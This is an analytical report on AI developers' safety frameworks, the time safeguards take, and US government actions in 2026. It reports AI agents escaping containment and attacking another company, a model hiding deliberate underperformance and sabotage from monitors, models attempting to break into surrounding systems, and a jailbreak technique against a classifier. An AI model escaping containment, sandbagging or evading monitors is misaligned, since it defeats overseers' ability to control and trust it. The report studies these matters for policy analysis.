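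Whether 144 extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how disruptive the safeguard is. They may well be acceptable if it is a filter that sometimes blocks a legitimate question about viruses. Few companies would accept them if the safeguard were a halt to all development, and their staff would be under pressure to find that the model was below the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its policy's threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore took the relatively undemanding step of publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work inside the company, similar to the analysis the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced this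 threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Precautionary activation can also become permanent. Once every new model passes the easy tests, a developer can no longer rule out the danger, so every new model gets the safeguards and the threshold no longer distinguishes between models. This does little harm if the safeguard is a filter the developer already runs, because the threshold has already served its purpose of getting the filter built.

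### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, version 3.0, removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic also published an assessment of how the policy had worked since 2023 alongside the rewrite.

Anthropic counted its ASL-3 safeguards as a success because it had put them in place at a reasonable cost and without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months with broadly similar frameworks, and some companies built their own filters against biological weapons. Legislators later drew on the same ideas when they began to require such frameworks.

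Crossing a threshold had not prompted the wider action that was hoped for, partly because the tests were ambiguous and partly because the US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the safeguards planned for higher levels also looked impossible for one company to implement. RAND, a research organisation, grades protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5. It describes SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

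Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Its main argument for dropping the promise was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

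#### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was revised four more times by July, when version 3.4 took effect. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. For example, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably mean security at about SL4.

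Two kinds of public document partly replace the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why the company believes the benefits justify them. If that explanation depends largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

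Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It has made a similar promise that applies if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic can pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

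A model meets the demanding "highly capable" condition if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to automated research. The July revision added that AI which only offsets a slowdown from other causes doesn't count. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration comes close to the second condition, but its analyses disagreed too widely to establish whether the condition was met, even though the threshold is numerical.

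#### The argument over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in an essay and acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund summarise the reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Besides the problem of rivals, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky also stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken, and thought that sufficient regulation was unlikely.

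Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had to either pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use an exception to escape it, or drop the promise openly, and they preferred the last. They also valued the Risk Reports because these cover models Anthropic uses internally, which can be dangerous before release.

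Williams and Freund worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company signals to everyone more strongly that it believes its own warnings by pausing than by publishing a report that calls the risk high but defends the release. They also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested promises it could still have made with little burden, such as minimum staffing for safety work. They argued that if the problem really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

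In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected instead that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The defence does not really answer this objection, because it concerns which policy is best from now on, and those people had already acted. A footnote in the old policy did allow an exception, but Williams and Freund found that many readers had thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

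The dispute continued in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers gave the dropped promise as one of their reasons, according to The Next Web.

The evidence supports part of each side's case. The commitment worked when one company could build the safeguard with a tolerable burden. Pausing would have been a far greater burden, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it. That makes the remaining promises to delay less believable, because they too would be hardest to keep when they mattered most.

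### Exceptions for risky rivals

Under its original framework, OpenAI would not release any model it rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI changed the rules to allow the release of high-risk models with safeguards, and said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The text of the exception is narrower than that summary suggests. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that ability, but only if it:

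- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announces the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic widened its exception over time. The first version of its policy allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed them if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 instead starts from looser requirements, which Anthropic will tighten if its rivals are careful or if it is clearly ahead. Google DeepMind has also written that its adoption of its own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

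The strength of the argument for such exceptions depends on how attackers choose a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that three equally capable models block 95, 80 and 60 percent of dangerous requests. Attackers who know which model has the weakest safeguards will use it and get 40 percent of their requests answered, whatever the other two developers do. But if attackers use whichever model they already have, and are spread evenly across the three, about 22 percent of their requests are answered. That rises to 33 percent if the most careful developer relaxes its safeguards to the level of the weakest, and to 40 percent if the second developer does the same.

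The exception is therefore most reasonable when the rival's model is open-weight, equally capable and well known, because an attacker can easily use it to avoid everyone else's safeguards. It is much harder to justify when the rival is another company with a slightly worse filter. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out most such cases, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

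### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares twelve AI companies' frameworks with risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It turns established practices into 65 weighted criteria and scores each company on all of them, with a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

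Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
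| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" when describing the most important actions, including a pause in development. Stelling and colleagues also warned that companies which measure their risk against competitors could weaken their standards together.

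The scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The criteria mostly record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The standard is also strict for an industry only a few years old. The assessment came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the top score applies to the earlier version, which still implied a pause.

Comparing companies is more useful than looking at their absolute scores, because a developer can't easily dismiss a practice as impractical when another has already adopted it. The widest gap is in governance. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies could fill both positions without waiting for scientific advances, such as a way to measure whether a model can help a novice make a virus.

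## How long developers have needed to put safeguards in place

A framework sets out what a developer intends to do, but the developer still has to build the safeguards. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long that takes: the biological safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the release of OpenAI's Astra.

Any estimate of how long a safeguard took depends on the starting date. Developers often announce a safeguard long before they need it, then do much of the engineering in the last few months. Counting from the announcement therefore overstates how long the work took, while counting from the first sign of danger leaves out work done before then.

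### Biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, 20 months after announcing the policy that described them. The first warning about a particular model came in February 2025, when Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still far enough below the threshold for helping people make weapons but had improved on some related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model even if nobody had shown that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards became mandatory, and it expected to need to correct the first version.

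Anthropic had already done some of the work. It had trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, and its security was meant to stop opportunistic thieves. In 2024 it had invited outsiders to attack an earlier version of its filters, and in January its researchers had published a design for better ones.

These filters, called classifiers, are language models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. It designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's restrictions. A single forbidden answer is of limited use to someone making a weapon, because the work takes a long time and they would need help repeatedly.

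Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testing a safeguard on the previous model saves time because the developer doesn't have to wait for the new one. Anthropic also set up a way to exempt trusted organisations whose legitimate research the classifiers would otherwise block.

Protecting the weights was a separate project with more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access. Another control limits how quickly data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which gives security staff more time to notice a theft. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but would need almost 12 days at one megabyte per second.

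#### What Anthropic had not finished

Anthropic released Opus 4 before it had finished several parts of this work. It called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and said it still had to improve its defences against sophisticated insiders. The classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Outside attackers had found a few jailbreaks that might work, and Anthropic said it knew how to fix them. Anthropic also had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards.

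Planning for the next level had also fallen behind. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, in the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the current policy lacked the detailed warning tests that the original promise included. Because of this omission, Anthropic lost time it could have spent preparing for later models, though Opus 4 itself was no more dangerous as a result.

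The whole preparation therefore took longer than the three months between the warning and the release, but probably no more than 20 months. A company that started in February without a classifier design would have found it much harder to be ready by May.

OpenAI gave even less public warning. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High, as Axios reported. One month is very little time to build such protections from scratch, so much of the work was probably done earlier. OpenAI had published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, 19 months before the release.

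### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic dropped the unfinished cyber category from its policy in February 2026 and had no cyber threshold when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. It still withheld the model from general release because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source programs, then fix those flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

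Withholding a model is a quick safeguard, because the developer only has to keep access restricted. Fixing the software flaws that Anthropic's model found was slower, and most of that work was outside the company's control. Someone has to confirm each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that the fix doesn't break anything. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the new version.

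Finding flaws faster helps little if the later steps are slow. Allison Sagraves, a consultant and former chief data officer of M&T Bank, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions have "nothing built to absorb this volume". Often nobody is clearly responsible for how quickly a flaw gets fixed. Banks have particular difficulty because their systems combine open-source components, outside suppliers and cloud services with heavily regulated transaction software.

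Suppose a company can confirm and repair 50 flaws a week and the model finds 1,000. The company needs 20 weeks to finish. If the model finds them twice as quickly, the company still needs about 20 weeks, but doubling its repair capacity would cut that to 10. If the company starts with the most serious flaws, the danger should fall faster than the number of outstanding flaws.

#### How much time the defenders gained

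The partners had about two months before Anthropic was offering customers newer models. By early June, these included Mythos 5 and a more tightly restricted version, Fable 5. The US government then forced Anthropic to suspend both for several weeks. Other developers were catching up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done almost as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's longest hacking tasks, and by the start of July the Chinese company Z.ai had a model, GLM-5.2, that reportedly rivalled Fable 5.

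With two months of early access, the company in the example would still have about 11 weeks of repairs to do. Its preparedness gap would begin when somebody who could do harm obtained similar abilities from any source, and outsiders can't date that moment precisely. The gap wouldn't necessarily last 11 weeks, because Fable 5's restrictions made it less useful to attackers than an unrestricted model.

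Organisations outside the first group had less time. Broadridge, which supplies software to financial companies, joined Glasswing in June. At the end of May, the governor of the Bank of England said that British banks had not yet worked out how to get access. Software suppliers such as Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Oracle were releasing many more fixes because of what Mythos had found. Their customers could benefit without using the model, but only if they installed the fixes promptly.

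Anthropic called Glasswing "a starting point" for work that would take years. The company delayed general access to a model but had no date for completing the repairs.

### OpenAI's preparations for Astra

Astra had the most detailed public timetable of the three cases. OpenAI had almost nine months' notice that its models might become dangerous at hacking, but it released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level.

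| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI starts planning as though each new model could reach High cyber capability |
| February 2026 | It releases the first model that it treats as High |
| July 20 | It discovers that AI agents in its tests have escaped and are attacking another company |
| Late July | It pauses some training for two weeks |
| August 7 | It announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
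| August 28 | It restarts a large training run that it had put on hold |
| September 1 | It confirms that Astra has reached the Critical level |
| September 3 | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had a head start on preventing misuse by customers, because few of its protections against it were new in August. It had strengthened them with each release since February, and had added monitors of the model's internal activity for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra.

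OpenAI was less prepared for danger inside its own research systems. It had monitored its internal coding agents and its most important training runs, but acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Astra was not involved in the July attack, but the attack showed that another unreleased model could do harm before any customer had access to it. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied them everywhere they were needed.

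#### What OpenAI built and delayed

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let it resume once it met stricter requirements. Programs that ran a model's code needed stronger isolation, and the company tried to design its network so that a single failure would not let a model reach the internet.

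The new monitoring begins with detectors that examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They send anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

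Once OpenAI could not rule out a Critical capability, it applied its strictest controls to all work with Astra and paused whatever did not comply. On August 18, a significant number of tasks were still waiting for more secure systems. The large training run resumed on August 28, almost six weeks after the July attack was discovered, but some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. OpenAI also said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but did not give the planned date.

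These pauses reduced the preparedness gap inside the company, because a model cannot attack anyone while it is not running. But Astra must have acquired its abilities before the August evaluation detected them, and OpenAI has not established how long the model ran with those abilities before the new controls applied to it.

#### What the refusal rates mean

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get harmful cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

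The comparison probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests came from attacking models that had practised on earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score low. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which is some evidence that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

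A determined attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. At Sol's 41 percent, that chance would be over 99 percent. The calculation is only illustrative because real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one request may well refuse a similar one.

The refusals are also only one protection. If classifiers caught nine out of ten of the requests that the model failed to refuse, an attacker would succeed in 0.85 percent of attempts and would have about an 8 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The nine-out-of-ten rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that the two protections fail for unrelated reasons. OpenAI trained its two biology protections separately to make shared failures less likely, but an especially well-disguised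 request could still get past both.

Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks serious enough to count under OpenAI's criteria, and none found any. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways to obtain help with attacks, which the company then tried to block. In a wider test of AI products in November, the US Government Accountability Office found that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

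Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, tested the biological safeguards. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 percent for Sol, but it also blocked 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent for Sol.

#### Who received the full cyber abilities

OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. It planned to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which checks users' identities and lets them use the model for authorised security work that the standard version would refuse.

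In one set of tasks, Astra had to write a program to prove that attackers could exploit a flaw. It completed 2.4 percent of them under the standard restrictions and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. Defenders need such programs to decide which flaws to repair first, but attackers can use them too. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of cyber requests, because the programme does not permit many of them.

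Much of the protection therefore depends on giving this access to the right people and keeping others out of their accounts. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, and it also plans for stolen accounts. These checks must continue for as long as the programme runs.

#### What remained unfinished at release

OpenAI released Astra with a monitor that looks for signs that the model is acting without permission. The monitor can stop a conversation, but it runs alongside the model, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. It also does not cover every way of using the model. For example, some requests from outside software carry no record linking them, and OpenAI cannot automatically pause a task made up of such requests.

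The monitor relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which had become less reliable evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could hide that it was performing poorly on purpose, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

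OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules on its own initiative. In a test based on the July attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures in such tests does not mean a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI had good evidence that Astra behaved better, but was less able to check Astra's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

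### The second training pause

On September 20, just over two weeks after the release, another AI agent in OpenAI's research systems gained limited internet access without permission. OpenAI disclosed the incident on September 25 and paused the training of its most capable models for the second time in less than three months. It resumed training on October 1.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the incident as a sign that the company's earlier security improvements were insufficient. This is true of the barriers, because the stricter network controls OpenAI introduced in August were meant to prevent this kind of access. The monitoring worked better. In July, an attack already involved hundreds of agents when OpenAI discovered it. In September, the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three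 minutes later (吴, 2026, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*). OpenAI considered the September incident less severe than the earlier ones.

Staff still took two and a half hours to stop the training run, much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for resolving its most serious alerts. It is unclear whether this alert was in that category.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it fixed before training resumed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports on a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.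 OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

Containing unreleased models took longer than the two-week pause in July. The second restart came 73 days after the discovery of the July attack, and the work may have taken even longer, since OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity in October. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

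Containment also gets harder as models improve. OpenAI tested whether models could exploit software similar to the outer layers of its own containment systems. Sol succeeded on 1 of 22 targets, and its successor, Astra, succeeded on 10. OpenAI's containment has further layers, so these results do not mean that Astra could escape. But developers can't assume that containment that worked for one model will work for the next.

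The second incident, in September, is weaker evidence about Astra's release because the protections that failed were around a model in training. It does not show that the classifiers, refusals and account checks applied to customers' use of Astra had failed. But it suggests that OpenAI was too confident in August about how soon it could secure its research systems.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

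The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the company discovered the attack by its own agents. The team's job was to assess whether models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. Dylan Scandinaro had led it for only about five months.

OpenAI denied this to TNW on August 18, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that, by both accounts, senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for particular dangers. The two sides disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

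Specialists who work beside the engineers may find problems sooner and have more influence over a model's design. A central team, on the other hand, can see connections between dangers and may find it easier to object when a product is close to release. It also gives outsiders someone to hold responsible.

OpenAI still slowed Astra's development in August and disclosed its second pause in September, so it remained able to act on a warning. But it made those decisions while public attention was intense, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do if only its own staff could see a danger.

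### Which protections take longest

The three cases suggest a rough order for how long different kinds of protection take to put in place. The times come from individual companies and were measured from different starting points, so they are more useful for comparing kinds of protection than for predicting how long the next one will take.

| Protection | Time in these cases |
|---|---|
| Restricting who can use a model | Immediate if the developer withholds it; longer if it has to check users |
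| Updating a classifier after someone finds a jailbreak | Days to weeks, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Introducing a new classifier | About three months after the first warning, with earlier research to build on |
| Training a model to refuse more reliably | About two months between the releases of Sol and Astra, plus any earlier research |
| Isolating and monitoring research systems | At least ten weeks at OpenAI |
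| Securing weights against criminal groups | Up to 20 months at Anthropic, with some work unfinished |
| Securing weights against the most capable states | Not currently possible |

Developers can wait for a warning before restricting access to a model, provided that someone has the authority to impose the restrictions. They can leave classifiers almost as late if they already have a working design. Safer training has to be included while the model is being made, so if a test reveals the danger just before release, the developer must either train the model further or rely on other protections.

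Security against theft has the widest range. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 covers criminal organisations and insiders. SL4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state hacking organisations, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to stop roughly the attackers in SL3, although it still had work to do on insiders.

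SL5 is not yet possible, and RAND expects that reaching it will probably require help from the national security community. A company can't shorten the work simply by spending more money, because some of the expertise and authority belongs to governments. A company that doesn't know how to build this protection also can't apply it in three months, the time Anthropic had between its warning and the release of Opus 4, or even in the 20 months after Anthropic announced ASL-3.

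Whether a developer was ready therefore depends on which attackers its safeguards have to stop. Anthropic was largely ready for novices who wanted Opus 4's help with biological weapons, and OpenAI had substantial protections against customers who wanted to misuse Astra. If safeguards must also stop a determined state, neither company had closed the preparedness gap. The protections that were faster to put in place don't make up for this, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without them and train it to stop refusing.

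## How long governments need to act

Companies cannot provide some protections on their own. A developer probably needs a government's help to stop a determined state from stealing its weights, and it cannot compel a careless rival to do anything. To act on a dangerous capability, a government needs information about the model, legal authority, expert staff and somebody responsible for deciding. It can improvise each of these quickly, but making them durable takes much longer.

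| Need | Quick version | Durable version |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A briefing from a willing developer, within days | A legal duty to report, which usually needs a statute |
| Legal authority | A new use of an old power, within days | A law written for AI, in one to five years |
| Expert staff | People borrowed from other agencies or from companies, within weeks | A team that can test models itself, in a year or more |
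| A responsible decision-maker | A minister or committee with a new assignment, within a day | Published criteria, a record of decisions and a way to appeal, in months to years |

A gap in one of the four can waste the others. Officials who have the authority to stop a release but no experts must rely on the developer or a competitor to describe the danger. If no official has that authority, experts can only give advice.

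### The American response to Mythos

The US government improvised all four in 2026. On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately warned the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo about the model's ability to find software flaws. They could act that quickly because Anthropic had already briefed senior officials.

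The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, Ovais Rehman Shah considers what could happen if hackers later broke into one of the five banks through a flaw of the kind that Bessent and Powell described. Shareholders could claim that the directors ignored a warning, and investors could claim that the bank should have disclosed the risk. The bank would have no official record of what its chief executive had heard, so a court would have to reconstruct the meeting from memories and news reports.

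Shah proposes that regulators decide in advance what justifies such a meeting and who must attend, then send a confidential summary that each bank's board has to consider. Regulators could write this guidance without a new law. It would also have to cover sectors other than finance, because hospitals and energy companies use much of the same software and had no representatives at the meeting.

#### The executive order of June 2

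President Trump signed an order on early access to AI models eight weeks after the meeting. He had postponed a nearly identical version in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

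The text, published as Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Intelligence and security agencies build a classified test of cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
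4. The government helps to choose those partners.

The order gave officials 60 days to design all this, and they finished roughly on time, in early August. The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Thirty days is about long enough for a cyber evaluation. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out a critical capability in Astra to confirming one. Thirty days is far too short for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices. The order's test covers only cyber capabilities anyway, so it would not apply to a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a virus.

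The White House decided not to publish the finished framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it requires secure storage and detailed access logs for models under review, and divides the review among various officials instead of assigning it to a single office. The NSA director decides which models are covered, but the public does not know who decides whether the government is satisfied with a model.

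#### The export controls of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders on June 9. Three days later, a US government letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

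The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all the other models the company tested, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

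On June 26, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and general access returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China. Before this order, it had never used one to cut off all foreigners, including those living in the United States, from a commercial product.

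### What the speed gained

Congress could not have passed a new law in time to deal with Fable 5 in June. Even if it had started the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it would have had about nine weeks. The old export law let the government act three days after the release. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock all the model's capabilities, acting that quickly might have prevented serious harm.

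The government also gained better information. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give it more access to future models and their safeguards before release, provide staff and computing power for government testing, and notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. These commitments are voluntary, but the company made them knowing that the government could impose controls.

There is much less evidence that the June 12 order itself prevented any harm. If weaker models could find the same flaws, attackers lost little when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic stands to benefit from this account, although it says that the Commerce Department's testers judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government may have had evidence it did not share, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was a false alarm.

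### What the improvised powers cost

Export law was a poor fit for the problem because it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, whereas the danger came from anyone who wanted to misuse the model. An American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks because the order made no exception for people using it to repair software.

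Developers also didn't learn what they had to do to avoid the same treatment. When the government partly relented in late June, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear which steps had satisfied officials. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, developers would have to stop releasing models, because every known safeguard has such weaknesses. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

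The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, so Anthropic was unlikely to get a quick ruling on whether the order was reasonable. The order's secrecy also made it harder to judge why the government had issued it. In February, the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute with the company, and some people suspected that the June order was a punishment. A published order with reasons would have helped them test that suspicion.

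#### Licensing in practice

The June 12 order also changed how other companies understood the word "voluntary". OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model to only a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider launch, although no law required OpenAI to wait for that approval.

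In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and influences when the public gets access. The Center for American Progress is a think tank critical of the administration, but critics with other politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the events of June as confirming an earlier prediction that the voluntary programme would become compulsory in practice.

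By October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions*, lists basic facts that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments.

The pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly be called "licensing", though an ordinary licensing system would be clearer. A licence applicant normally knows the conditions, receives a decision and can challenge a refusal. A company under informal pressure may face the same delay without any of these protections. The government is also in a weaker position than a real licensing authority. Another Just Security article points out that the administration could not lawfully have made early access compulsory without a statutory basis, so a company willing to go to court might refuse.

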